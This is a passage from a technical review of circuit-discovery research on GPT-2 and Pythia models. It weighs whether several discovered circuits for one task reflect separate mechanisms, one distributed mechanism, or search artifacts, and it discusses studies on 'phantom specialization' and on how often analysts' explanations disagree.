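Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms for the task coexist and are active in ordinary runs, unlike backups that respond only to damage. If A and B were independent in the way the two copies of X are, the model could lose one and still answer with the other. But removing A drops accuracy to about chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain and B can do the task when the rest of the model is switched off.

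One possible reason is that both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share. Another is interference. Without A, more than 30,000 edges outside B are still active, and together they may work against the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A adds 4 to the score of the right name relative to the wrong one, B also adds 4, and the rest of the model subtracts 4:

| What runs | Score |
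|---|---|
| The full model | 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 |
| A alone | 4 |
| B alone | 4 |
| Everything except A | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Everything except B | 4 − 4 = 0 |

A and B share no edges, and each scores perfectly on both the forward and the reverse test. Neither explains how the full model arrives at 4, because that result depends on both circuits and on the part of the model that opposes them. On this second interpretation, GPT-2 has one mechanism spread over much of the network, and each search samples a different part of it.

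Much of what Chen and colleagues write fits this reading too. They argue for a "more distributed view" of computation and support it with a counting proof. The number of ways to choose 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small has more than 1,900 digits. These sets can have far fewer noticeably different effects on the output, so many must have almost the same effect, and some of these overlap very little. The proof treats the effects of edges as approximately additive and assumes that pruning changes the model's scores only slightly. It therefore assumes that faithful circuits exist and shows that they need not be unique, but it gives no reason to think that the model runs each of them as a separate mechanism.

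The third reading is that the search finds solutions the model doesn't use. With a separate switch for each of 32,491 edges, training may find a combination that gives the right answer only because everything else is off. The smallest circuit in the study looks like an example. Chen and colleagues took the 11 edges common to all 20 of the penalised circuits and searched for the smallest subset that still worked. Three edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy:

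input → MLP 0 → values of head 7 in layer 10 → output

This head receives no input for its queries and keys, which normally determine where it attends, so it can't pick out a name and should give every word in the sentence equal weight. The main remaining difference between the two names is that the wrong one occurs twice. To favour the right one, the head must lower the score of whatever it attends to, so that the repeated name's score falls further. This matches Wang and colleagues' analysis of the intact model, in which the same head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The small circuit probably gets the right answer by counting names, using a head that normally lowers the right answer's score. That would be a misleading account of how GPT-2 does the task, despite the circuit's high score.

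The intact model also works without this chain. Cutting any one of the three edges breaks the chain, but accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, so the model then usually ranks the wrong name higher. Since one cut already breaks the chain, the further drop must involve other routes that share these edges.

This weakens the completeness results. If cutting two edges ruins the model's performance, a circuit that includes those two is likely to pass the reverse test whatever else it contains. If A and B include the three edges, as the other penalised circuits do, the model's low accuracy when either circuit is removed is little evidence about the circuit's other thousand or so edges. The rest of the model also scores low partly because DiscoGP's training is designed to produce that result.

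Chen and colleagues tried to show that even these three edges are dispensable as a group, but failed for the mixed set of sentences. Removing all three edges from the circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They then separated the sentences by the order of the names and found good circuits for each order. But within one order, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone, which is an easier task than the original.

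The completeness results therefore count against the first reading in its simplest form, in which A and B are independent mechanisms. They don't distinguish the second reading from the third. Each may be true of a different part of the same circuit, if a search takes some edges from a distributed mechanism and adds others that help only in isolation.

### Different edges for the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a version of the second reading. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. Both warn against treating the output of one search as *the* circuit for a task, but they give different interpretations of the differences between circuits.

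The task is again copying. A prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words from all the bands in proportion to how common they are. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with newly drawn words each time, on each of five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

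In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38.5%. Most of the difference between bands therefore also appeared when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same band. Across the five models, the two figures differed by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others:

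transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

If edges found only for rare words raise accuracy by 50 points on rare words and by 10 points on the other frequency bands, the efficiency is 10/50, or 20%, and the edges are specialised. The measured efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so edges that seemed specific to one band helped nearly as much with all the others.

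These edges scored 0% on their own. The edges found in most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. When the researchers swapped internal values between runs with rare and common words, the values were interchangeable. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but perform the same function.

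But the circuits were not all fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. In the experiment on verbs, where the circuits for rare words weren't systematically larger, the circuits from the more common bands mostly transferred better.

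A failure to find specialisation is informative only if the tests could have detected it. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy the word that had followed the query earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests detected the differences in both edges and function.

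Of the tasks in these studies of rival circuits, the memorised table is the closest to factual recall. It suggests that the method would detect a model copying some answers and recalling others. It doesn't show whether two circuits for recalling the same fact are one mechanism.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to circuits A and B in GPT-2. The copying circuits share a substantial core that does most of the copying, whereas A and B have only 96 edges in common. Unlike the search for the copying circuits, ACDC was not set up to avoid earlier circuits, and it filled the removed edges with values from other prompts instead of zeros. Testing whether A's own edges can substitute for B's would be more informative than measuring how much the two circuits overlap.

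### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, uses a much wider range of methods and reaches a different conclusion. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems reach decisions. If providers use circuits for this, two competent analysts with the same tool should produce compatible accounts. Mahale tests whether they would, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task with Mary and John.

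The study combined settings from published implementations for scoring edges, replacing removed edges, corrupting the prompts, measuring success, setting the threshold, choosing the prompt version and drawing the random sample. Mahale fixed the plan before running the main experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. A program turned each circuit into a standard statement of its size and the layers it mainly lies in.

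The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among pairs of circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed in 27.1% of cases, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain some reliable information about location, but not enough to ensure that two analysts agree.

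Standardising one setting didn't solve the problem either. The measure of success influenced the statements most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when it was fixed. Changing the random sample made almost no difference. The combination of the inserted value and the corrupted prompts had the most influence on a circuit's size. Standardising only these two would make the circuits more similar in size but would hardly change how often the statements disagree.

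Mahale considers phantom specialization the strongest objection to the study. If all the circuits did the same work, the statements would differ only because each analyst happened to find a different version of one mechanism. But the circuits also behaved differently, disagreeing 39.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

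These circuits may differ because many are poor. In a choice between two names, two circuits that are each right for 90% of the sentences must agree on at least 80% of them. Agreement of about 60% suggests that many of these circuits do the task badly when run alone. About a third have only ten edges. Just over half passed a threshold for comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing a circuit does, not how well the circuit works alone. As the necessity tests on facts showed, a circuit whose removal does damage may still be unable to produce the answer.

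The disagreement with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is therefore smaller than it looks. That study held the search method and the inserted values fixed, and its circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Mahale included whatever would be acceptable by the standards of published work. Quite possibly, circuits that pass the same demanding test do similar work, while the tests researchers actually use let through many circuits that don't.

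Mahale studied only one model and one task, and did not test factual recall. Researchers could run the overlap-penalised search on a fact that a model recalls well, such as Jordan's sport, until they had two circuits that each produce "basketball" on their own. They could then change single components in the full model and check whether each circuit predicts the result. If changing a component found only in the first circuit changes the full model's answer, the second circuit's prediction will be wrong, as B's alone was when A was set to 1.
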